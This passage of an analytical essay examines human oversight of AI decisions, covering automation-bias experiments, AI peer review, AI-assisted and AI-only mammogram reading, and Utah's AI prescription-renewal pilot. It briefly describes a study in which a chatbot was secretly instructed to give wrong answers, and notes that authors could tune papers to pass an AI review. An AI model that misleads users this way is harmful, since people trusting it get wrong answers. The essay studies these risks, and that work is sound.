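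Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions rather than created something. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better.

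All four studies are out of date as evidence about AI. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and systems have improved enormously since. Their results suggest that as AI overtakes people on more tasks, human involvement is likely to lower accuracy on more of them. The four studies' findings about people are less likely to be out of date, although they too need testing with current systems.

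### Pathologists and a fallible AI

A more recent experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), used a working AI and the errors it actually made. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They did this alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half the images.

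The AI's estimates reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

A laboratory, however, often needs to know whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for a genetic test, and the researchers took 25% as the cut-off. In 67 of 560 assisted judgements, an expert switched to the AI's side of the cut-off. The switch corrected an error in 29 of these cases and introduced one in the other 38. So although the advice improved the average estimate, it caused more errors about the cut-off than it corrected.

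Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% of earlier medical studies. This rate is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong from the start. The chance that a wrong AI estimate overturns a right judgement must therefore be higher than 7%. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because experts sometimes give a different estimate when they see the same image again, and no group repeated the task without the AI to measure how often this happens.

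Experts made 19 harmful changes with the time limit and 19 without it. But when they made such a change under time pressure, they were off by 27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4 without the limit. They also moved further towards the AI's estimate. Experts with longer careers relied on the AI less, while experts who felt more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign that the review was thorough.

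### Cognitive surrender to a chatbot

Unlike a gauge or a cell detector, a language model can produce arguments for a wrong answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do with such answers in three experiments with 1,372 participants. They gave participants reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and let them ask an AI chatbot for help. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give correct answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others.

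People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, the accuracy of people with the chatbot was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it misled them. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny and letting it replace both intuition and deliberation.

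If those two effects stayed the same whatever the chatbot's accuracy, access to it would raise overall accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Most current models would exceed that rate on puzzles like these, so people who surrender to the chatbot can still get better results. But they are no use as reviewers, because someone who had solved the puzzles unaided would have caught more of the chatbot's errors than the people who consulted it did.

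The participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments solved short puzzles that had little to do with their work, and a professional who has to sign a decision may take more care. In the third experiment, paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback after each answer improved their performance but did not remove the harm from the AI's wrong answers.

### Remedies, and what they cost

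The most obvious remedy for over-reliance is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs on 199 people. In the other two designs, people had to wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

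The larger drawback is the extra time. In the worked example, a full human decision costs $6 and a review costs $2. A reviewer who decides each case first does the full job, so each review costs at least $6. If the AI errs in 5% of cases and each error costs $100, even a perfect reviewer saves only $5 a case, so review is no longer worthwhile. If each error costs $1,000, the reviewer needs to catch only 12% of the errors to cover the $6, and the extra time is easy to justify.

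Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's output doesn't guarantee an independent opinion either. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, points out that reviewers who know which issues an AI report will cover may change what they investigate, even if they only receive the report after submitting their own. For example, a reviewer may not check the arithmetic if they expect the AI to do it.

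Explaining the AI's advice is cheaper but has helped less. According to Amin and colleagues, explanations do not appear to reduce over-reliance, and some studies found that they increased it. In Skitka's research, displayed reminders had no effect, and training reduced only commission errors. Removing time pressure is more promising, since Rosbach and colleagues found that people relied on the AI less without a countdown, but it raises the cost of each review.

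Developers could also change the AI instead of the reviewer. Amin and colleagues suggest training systems to predict what people miss, which would lower the overlap and leave less evidence for the person to count twice. An organisation could follow Agarwal and colleagues and assign each case to either a person or the AI. That avoids having to combine two opinions, but nobody sees the cases the AI decides.

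### How reliable AI leads to its own review being cut

Suppose the AI in the example makes 100,000 decisions a year, and a person reviews all of them for $200,000. At first the AI errs in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. These 3,000 corrections save $300,000.

The AI then improves until it errs in 2% of cases. The reviewer sees one error in every 50 cases instead of one in every 20, becomes less attentive, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, and catches only 30% of the errors. (Both catch rates are invented for illustration.) The review now produces 600 corrections, worth $60,000, but still costs $200,000, so a manager who looks at these figures will cut it.

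The manager is right if only the organisation's own costs count, since even a reviewer who still caught 60% of errors would save it only $120,000. But if each error costs the organisation and its customers $400 in total, the 600 corrections are worth $240,000, and the review should stay.

The manager has also overestimated how much the AI improved. Corrections fell fivefold, from 3% of decisions to 0.6%, but the AI's error rate fell only from 5% to 2%. The rest of the drop in corrections came from reviewers missing more errors. After the cut, corrections fall to zero, and the organisation loses its only measure of error that didn't come from the AI. If an update or a change in the customers then pushes the error rate back to 5%, the organisation will learn of it only from complaints, which cover only the kinds of error that people notice and report.

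Some evidence supports each step, but the experiments lasted hours or weeks, and none followed an organisation from introducing human review to removing it. The sequence also isn't inevitable, because a company can stop reviewing every case and still measure errors separately.

In the example, people could decide a random 2,000 cases a year without seeing the AI's answers, for $12,000. A more senior colleague would have to settle the disagreements, about 120 cases, because the staff err in 4% of cases and the AI now errs in 2%. The estimated range for the AI's error rate would be roughly 1.4% to 2.6%, which is precise enough to notice a return to 5%. The company has to give the people who do this enough cases to stay in practice, so that they can still make the decision themselves.

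### When nobody knows the right answer

Catch rates and false overrides can be measured only if someone can eventually say which answer was right, and often nobody can. For example, a reviewer for an academic journal judges whether a paper is sound and important, and no later event settles whether the review was good.

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared human and AI reviews of academic papers in 2026, as Times Higher Education reported. They run rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review drafts before journal submission. They took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Anthropic's Claude Opus review the same papers. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors compared ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King said he had expected to find a justification for human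 reviewing, and the result counts against his own service, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for it.

The human result rests on few judgements. If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% means 26 of 30 judgements, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. In a newsletter, the political scientist Musgrave raised the more basic objection that the judges saw the reviews but not the papers. They could tell whether a review was clear, thorough and well organised, but not whether its criticisms were correct, so an AI review could win even if it confidently attacked a flaw the paper didn't have.

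Musgrave also objects that King and Worthington had no test to separate the style of AI writing from its content, although they mention that AI judges tend to prefer AI-written text. The judges also scored each review against rapidPeer's criteria, whereas Musgrave argues that a good human reviewer finds the few points that matter most instead of working through a list. He had an AI model review the study, and it produced much the same criticisms. He found them persuasive but still rejects the idea that such reviews can replace human judgement.

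So "better" in this study means that readers preferred the AI's reviews by a given set of standards. That preference has some value, because authors and editors also read reviews, but it doesn't show that the AI would catch more bad papers or let through more good ones.

Researchers can get closer to that by planting errors. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes a 2026 preprint in which Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues gave 15 language models the papers from a 2008 experiment on medical reviewers. In that experiment, 607 people reviewed papers on clinical trials that contained deliberate mistakes in method, such as faulty randomisation, and found 27% of the mistakes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and the weakest found more than half.

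The catch rate is real, but the comparison with human reviewers overstates the models' advantage. Nobody had asked the human reviewers to list every mistake, and many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. A catch rate also means little without the rate of false alarms, since a reviewer who objected to everything would find every planted error. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a journal would be unwise to rely on human reviewers alone to find errors of this kind.

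Other studies measure AI reviews against human ones. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5 Pro with paid experts who had rated economics and social science papers. It treats the experts' ratings as a good but noisy guide rather than the truth. Agreement with experts can show that an AI is a reasonable substitute, but not that it is better, because every disagreement counts against the AI.

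Results also depend on how people use the AI. *More Versus Better* (2026), a study by the journal *Organization Science* of the reviews it received, reports that AI-generated writing in them was of lower quality and covered a narrower range of topics than human writing. Busy reviewers who paste in a chatbot's text may get much worse results than researchers who give a strong model careful instructions. In an older trial with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3, presented at the Peer Review Congress, people working with an AI received the highest quality scores. Both models are long out of date, so the trial doesn't show whether people still add anything.

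Gans proposes a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A journal would randomly vary which reviewers receive the AI's assessment, then compare how much reviewers disagree depending on how many of them received it. If those who see the assessment agree with each other much more than those who don't, the AI is shaping their opinions. The test can show that a journal's three reviewers are providing little more than one independent opinion, but not whether they are converging on the truth or on a shared mistake.

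King and Worthington themselves warn that AI favours conventional ideas and could push science towards uniform conclusions. Yet the policy they consider most realistic is for some journals to stop routinely commissioning human reviews. An author would submit the paper with an AI review, generated from the journal's official instructions, and a reply to that review. The editor could run a second AI review with private instructions and consult a human reviewer only if necessary. The private instructions matter because an author could run the official ones in advance and revise the paper until the AI review identifies no more problems.

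Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* argues that replacing human reviewers with AI would lose more than a way of finding errors. A human reviewer belongs to the same field as the author, can be persuaded, and can be embarrassed to be wrong. This argument is about the purpose of review, so measuring how many errors the AI catches can't settle it. In practice, a journal that stops commissioning human reviews also has no reviewers whose disagreement it could measure, and nothing to compare the AI's next version with.

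## Breast cancer screening: two readers, one reader, no reader

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. Ten years later the United States has more radiologists, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026), and they are more expensive to employ, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists with AI* (2026). Semafor says this growth happened because AI made radiologists more effective and so increased demand for them. Radiology Business points to rising demand for medical imaging, which could have raised both numbers and pay without AI. Neither article gives figures, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed.

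Hinton's forecast was about a whole profession, but a profession can grow while it loses one of its tasks to AI. Reading screening mammograms, the breast X-rays of women without symptoms, is a strong candidate for such a task. The work is repetitive and nearly all the scans are normal. A biopsy or a later diagnosis also tends to show whether the reader was right, which makes a reader's errors much easier to count than those of someone who reviews academic papers.

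### How a score decides who reads a scan

In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. In the German programme, if either finds something suspicious, they discuss the scan with a senior colleague and recall the woman for more tests if the suspicion remains. Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that the second reading improves accuracy but doubles the labour of reading mammograms, most of which are negative.

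Even two readers miss many cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, German screening found only 70% to 72% of breast cancers between 2011 and 2016. An interval cancer is one found after a clear scan and before the next scan is due.

An AI can score each scan for how suspicious it looks, and the programme then decides how many people read scans with a given score:

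| Arrangement | Scans with low scores | Scans with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | Two readers | Two readers |
| AI replaces the second reader | One reader | Two readers |
| AI replaces both readers | No reader | One or two readers |

In the middle row a radiologist still decides every case. Replacement starts in the bottom row, where the AI's "normal" becomes the result.

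### The Swedish trial

The best evidence for dropping the second reader comes from the MASAI trial, which four screening sites in southwest Sweden ran between April 2021 and December 2022. Software randomly assigned the scans of 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading with an AI called Transpara (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The radiologists knew which group the scans belonged to, but the women did not. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

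Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but saw Transpara's marks on suspicious areas only after finishing their own reading. The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, hoping this would prevent false alarms on low-scoring scans and missed cancers on high-scoring ones. They called this influence a "beneficial bias".

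The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, required another two years of follow-up. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported it in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
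| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With the AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened (plausible range 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women, 76 of whom were diagnosed with cancer.

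The Swedish radiologists often overruled the AI, recalling only 39% of the women whose scans were in roughly the most suspicious 1%, although the researchers had told them to recall these women unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. In the experiment with planted errors described earlier, by contrast, radiologists went along with most of the AI's wrong ratings. The Swedish radiologists were assessing real patients, and 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience of screening.

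The opposite mistake is harder to detect. A radiologist who reads a scan less carefully because its score is low may miss a cancer, and most scans had no second reader to catch the error. The missed cancer would show up later as an interval cancer.

### What the interval cancers establish

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The rate of interval cancers with the AI was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The whole range lies below 1.20, so the AI met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority.

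This result makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it does not rule out a modest one. An 18% rise, the top of the range, would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women. Whether a programme should accept that risk in return for 44% fewer readings is a value judgement. The result also does not show that the AI reduced interval cancers, since the range includes 1 and a fall of 12% could easily be chance. It applies only to the method the trial used, in which a radiologist looked at every scan.

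The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but part of it may come from overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Radiologists using the AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while the rates imply about 11 fewer interval cancers in the AI group (82 against 93). The AI group therefore had about 65 more diagnoses in total, although two randomised groups of almost the same size should contain about the same number of women with cancer. Some of that gap may be luck. The rest would be cancers that double reading would have found at the next screening, or overdiagnosed cancers, which raise the sensitivity figure even though finding them does the woman no good.

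The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Most of the increase came from small invasive tumours, and Hernström and colleagues saw no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. But MASAI has not reported on breast cancer deaths.

The Swedish evidence also comes from one trial, with one AI and one make of X-ray machine. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published between 2015 and 2025, pooled the accuracy of AI systems working alone. On average, these systems gave a scan with cancer a higher score than a scan without it 89% of the time, but in a new programme that figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. A hospital elsewhere can't assume it would get Sweden's results.

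### The German study and its self-selected readers

A German study called PRAIM covered more than four times as many women as MASAI, but its evidence is weaker. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 screenings at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose, scan by scan, whether to use viewing software with an AI. The AI was made by Vara, a Berlin company that employs some of the study's authors. It tagged scans that looked clearly normal, and if a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious scans normal, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area.

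After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. More than half of the additional cancers were confined to the milk ducts, where overdiagnosis is a particular concern. The rise in invasive cancers was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Letting radiologists choose when to use the AI distorted the comparison. Some used the AI software to read the scans it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because the usual software had better tools for difficult cases. The group without AI therefore contained more cancer to begin with. Eisemann and colleagues call this "severe selection bias", and they had to change their planned analysis by weighting the data so that the two groups matched on which radiologists had read the scans and on whether the AI had tagged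 them normal.

Weighting changed the recall rate with the AI from higher than the rate without it to slightly lower. In the raw figures, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.4 without it. In the weighted figures, they recalled 37.4 and 38.3. Several checks of the method gave similar results, but weighting can balance only the influences that researchers know about and have recorded. Random assignment in MASAI balanced the others too, apart from chance differences.

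PRAIM is more useful as evidence of how radiologists respond to an AI at work. The safety net issued alerts that conflicted with the radiologists' readings in 2,233 cases. The radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, and 204 of these women turned out to have cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

Radiologists spent less time on scans that the AI had tagged "normal", typically 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for scans it had left unclassified. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may "exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms. If so, it may also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among scans that the AI considered normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when at least one of them used the AI software and 2.3 when neither did. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers respectively, and the radiologists'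 choices about which software to use could explain the difference. Still, a lower rate with the AI software is what one would expect if the tag made radiologists look less carefully.

### The cost of reading nothing

Eisemann and colleagues also simulated replacing radiologists entirely for the scans that the AI had tagged normal (262,055 scans, or 56.7% of the total). Radiologists had found cancer in 45 of them. For every 10,000 scans that the AI reported alone, the programme would need 20,000 fewer readings by radiologists and would miss about 1.7 cancers that they had found. About 115 healthy women would also avoid being called back for tests.

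A programme that screens 10,000 women would have about 5,670 scans tagged normal. If two radiologists went on reading all the others, its choices would look like this:

| Who reads the scans tagged normal | Total readings | Cancers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 20,000 | none |
| One radiologist | about 14,300 | between 0 and 1 |
| Nobody | about 8,700 | about 1 |

Radiologists did about 11,600 readings for each cancer they found among the tagged scans, compared with about 320 across the whole programme. At the average of 39 seconds that PRAIM recorded for tagged scans, 11,600 readings take around 126 hours. Radiologists could quite possibly save more lives by spending that time on suspicious scans or biopsies, but only if the programme let them do so instead of employing fewer radiologists.

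In the simulation, radiologists still found 16.7% more cancers with AI than without it, because the safety net added far more detections than AI-only reporting lost. This is weaker support for replacement than it seems, because a programme could use the safety net and keep a reader for every scan, which would add those detections without the losses from AI-only reporting.

The figure of 1.7 also leaves out the cancers that neither the AI nor the radiologists noticed. These would be missed with or without the radiologists, but they matter to a woman deciding how far to trust an all-clear from the AI. Radiologists in PRAIM found about 62 cancers per 10,000 women. If German screening finds about 70% of cancers, another 27 or so went unnoticed. Suppose the AI had tagged a fifth of those 27 as normal (the share is invented, since the study had not yet followed the women for long enough to measure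 it). Then about 11 in every 10,000 of its all-clears would be wrong.

Programmes can cut human readings further by accepting more missed cancers. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 scans in which sending only the high-risk scans to a radiologist would have cut human readings by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In the German simulation, the corresponding figures were 57% and 1.6%. Both sets of results are hypothetical, calculated after people had already read the scans.

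### Vara's certificate

In September 2026, Vara announced that it had obtained European certification for an AI that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The certificate allows Vara to sell the product for this use in the European Union and places it in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. Vara says the certification is the first of its kind for breast imaging. In 2018, American regulators had already authorised an AI that checks retinal images for diabetic eye disease without a clinician, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

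At least one radiologist must read every scan that Vara's AI does not classify as clearly normal. The simulation in PRAIM kept two radiologists for those scans. A programme that used only one would save more work than the simulation suggests, but it would take on a risk that the simulation did not measure.

Independent evidence for the new mode is thin. The Next Web points out that Vara has not said which assessment body certified the product, so outsiders cannot easily find out what persuaded that body. Vara cites PRAIM as an important part of its evidence, but in that study two radiologists read every scan. Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* describes an earlier study of nearly 1.2 million mammograms that did examine an AI that filtered out normal scans, but the study was retrospective and Vara's own researchers took part in it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*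 supports AI as a second reader but concludes that the evidence for an autonomous replacement "has not been produced".

Vara does not name a programme that uses the new mode in its announcements. In a post about the certification, its chief executive writes that screening programmes will not adopt it "tomorrow" and are not meant to. Programmes can adopt it only if national guidelines allow it, and the medical website DocCheck reports that in Germany, Vara's home market, two independent doctors still have to read each scan.

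Vara credits the certification mainly to a monitoring system called ATMON. The company says ATMON sets the threshold for "normal" at each site and tracks changes in X-ray equipment, daily performance signals, cancer detection and recalls. If a signal moves outside its limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read every mammogram.

A system like this is clearly necessary. When researchers tried Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, the live scans differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset the AI's thresholds, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A threshold chosen for one version of the software may also be wrong for the next. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, the newer version of one commercial model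 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version.

ATMON may well detect a new X-ray machine or a jump in the number of "normal" results within days, but daily signals reveal little about missed cancers. At a site that screens 20,000 women a year, PRAIM's rates imply that the AI would report about 11,300 scans alone and miss about two cancers that radiologists would have found. If it missed four the following year, nobody could tell whether the AI had got worse or the site had been unlucky. Having radiologists reread a random 2% of the scans the AI reported alone, the kind of audit that works for a retailer's refunds, would find a missed cancer about once every 26 years. A programme can count the misses only by following the women through cancer registries for years and combining the figures from many sites.

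Going back to full reading also requires enough radiologists to do it. A programme that had cut its readings from 20,000 to 8,700 per 10,000 women would suddenly need to do 2.3 times as many readings. In MASAI, software failures sent 342 scans to ordinary double reading, which was easy because the trial's radiologists were already double reading every day. Vara's chief executive compares the arrangement to an autopilot that hands control back to experienced pilots. As Bainbridge described, the people who take over need to have stayed in practice, and a programme that has cut its spending on salaries may no longer employ them.

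### The NHS keeps a specialist on every scan

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is testing a smaller step. In November 2026 it began inviting women to join a trial called EDITH, which NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes as the largest of its kind in the world. Nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites are due to take part over three years, at a cost of £10 million. Two specialists now check each scan, and the trial will test whether one specialist with an AI is enough for most scans. NHS England promises that a specialist will still see every scan and that staff will make all the clinical decisions.

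Earlier British data give some reason to expect this to work. The study of Google's AI also looked back at 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services and followed the women for 39 months. The AI detected 54% of the cancers found by the end of that period, compared with 44% for the first human reader, and raised slightly more false alarms. In a simulation where it replaced the second reader, reading time fell by 32% and the number of cancers detected rose by 17.7%.

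EDITH should show whether Sweden's results hold in another health system. Because a specialist will look at every scan, EDITH cannot directly test what happens when nobody does. It could still help in deciding whether to let AI read scans alone. For that, the researchers would need to record how often the specialist finds a cancer on a scan that the AI classified as normal, and follow up the women whom both cleared.

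### A proposal in New York

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. At a panel on 25 March 2026, he said his hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI immediately if they were ready to take on the regulations. Radiology Business reported that he proposed having AI read mammograms first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones, which could bring "major savings" and give more women access to screening. He asked the other hospital chiefs on the panel whether there was any reason not to press New York State to change its rules. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said it would be "a game-changer".

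David Lubarsky, who heads another hospital network, said that his AI was better than human beings and that its negative results were wrong only about 3 times in 10,000 for women who were not at high risk. Breast cancer is rare among the women screened, so a low error rate is easier to achieve than it sounds. On the German figures, a machine that called every scan normal would be wrong only about 90 times in 10,000. Judging Lubarsky's claim would require knowing how many cancers the women had in total and how long the hospital followed them afterwards.

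Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death" and that hospitals are happy to cut costs at patients' expense as long as it is legal. The German simulation suggests that harm would be much rarer than he implies, at least for scans that a well-tested AI considers clearly normal. But Suhail has a point that the proposal has had little testing. American hospitals usually have one radiologist read a mammogram, so Katz's plan would go from one reader to none, whereas MASAI went from two to one. Katz would also let AI clear every scan that it didn't find abnormal, including the doubtful ones that Vara's system must pass to a radiologist.

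Suhail's remark about costs comes down to who pays for a missed cancer. Suppose a reading costs $10 and the AI's misses are as rare as in the German simulation. With one reader per scan, a hospital would save about 5,800 readings, or $58,000, for each cancer that it missed as a result. If it expected to pay $500,000 in compensation for each of those cancers, it would keep the radiologist. If most of the women never sued, or the hospital could pass the claims on to the AI's manufacturer, it would save money by removing the radiologist, and the women would bear most of the harm. (All the dollar figures are invented.)

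Today a radiologist signs the report and can be held responsible for it. When an AI reports alone, the hospital, the screening programme or the manufacturer has to take on that responsibility. Eisemann and colleagues write that guidelines should define where AI may replace double reading, after the risks, benefits and legal implications have been assessed. Neither Vara's announcement nor Radiology Business's account of what hospital chiefs said on the New York panel mentions who would compensate a woman whose cancer an AI had missed.

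## Prescription renewals in Utah: removing the doctor in stages

In January 2026 Utah announced that a company called Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), it was the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI could legally take part in such decisions. Before the first patient used the system, the state had a contract that set a schedule for withdrawing the doctor, while breast screening programmes are still debating whether any scan can go without a human reader.

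### What the state agreed not to enforce

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can temporarily waive particular state rules for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence when its AI renews a prescription within the agreed limits. It also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled. Patients kept their right to sue.

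The agreement lists 192 drugs and drug combinations, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic left out injectables too. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

### From the request to the pharmacy

A patient opens a free account, and an outside service confirms their identity. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks the name and reads the drug and dose. Doctronic then looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

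Next, a chatbot asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or sends the case to a doctor. The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.

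Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and says the fee may fall as the programme grows, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, $4 would buy 96 seconds of a doctor's time, and Doctronic also has to pay for the identity check. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to reduce the doctor's role.

### Three phases and two ways of counting to 250

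The agreement reduces the doctor's part in three phases:

| Phase | What doctors review | Original length |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| Two | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy | Next 1,000 patients |
| Three | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Remainder of the pilot |

The AI starts to replace the doctor in phase two, because its decision takes effect before a doctor has seen the case. How much that matters depends on the drug. If a doctor finds a few days later that a patient should stop taking a cholesterol tablet, the patient will have taken only a few days' worth of the 90-day supply. The same delay could be disastrous for someone who is bleeding and has just renewed a blood thinner.

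According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has changed the contract so that each group of medications moves to phase two separately, after doctors have checked 250 prescriptions in that group. The agreement as signed counted 250 patients in total, although Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that the count was by class of medication. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals in advance. Each move to phase two also needs the office's approval.

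The office says a tool must reach a numeric rate of agreement with the doctors before it advances. The October 2025 agreement requires Doctronic to measure that rate, among other things, but sets no pass mark.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* calls the sample small. Neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the percentages.

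The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and the doctors considered 69% of the escalations appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, where the doctor wanted more information |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87, where the doctor thought the AI too cautious |

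The AI and the doctors agreed in about 85% of cases. A program that renewed everything would have agreed with the doctors in about 74%, assuming the doctors would have renewed the 87 prescriptions they thought the AI had escalated unnecessarily. The 258 requests where the doctor wanted something more before renewing are a more important test. The AI escalated 193 of them, or three-quarters, and recommended renewal for the other 65.

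Those 65 cases, the remaining 9% of the AI's recommendations, were not necessarily mistakes. The reviewing doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then looked at the case. The second doctor usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of the AI's recommendations, and neither did in about 22 per 1,000 requests.

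The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. A second opinion could therefore only raise the approval rate. The two doctors disagreed in most of the cases they both saw, so a second doctor might well have questioned some of the 655 approvals. Sending a random sample of those approvals to a second doctor would have shown how many.

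The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They may have been honest, but their employer benefits from a high rate of agreement and fewer escalations. The state has begun an independent review. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state says it is in no hurry for that. If Doctronic retunes the AI, the results so far will describe an older version.

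Doctronic had also told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. The company ran that study itself, on a different task, so the 91% figure is more relevant to renewals despite its faults.

### What neither the AI nor the doctor could see

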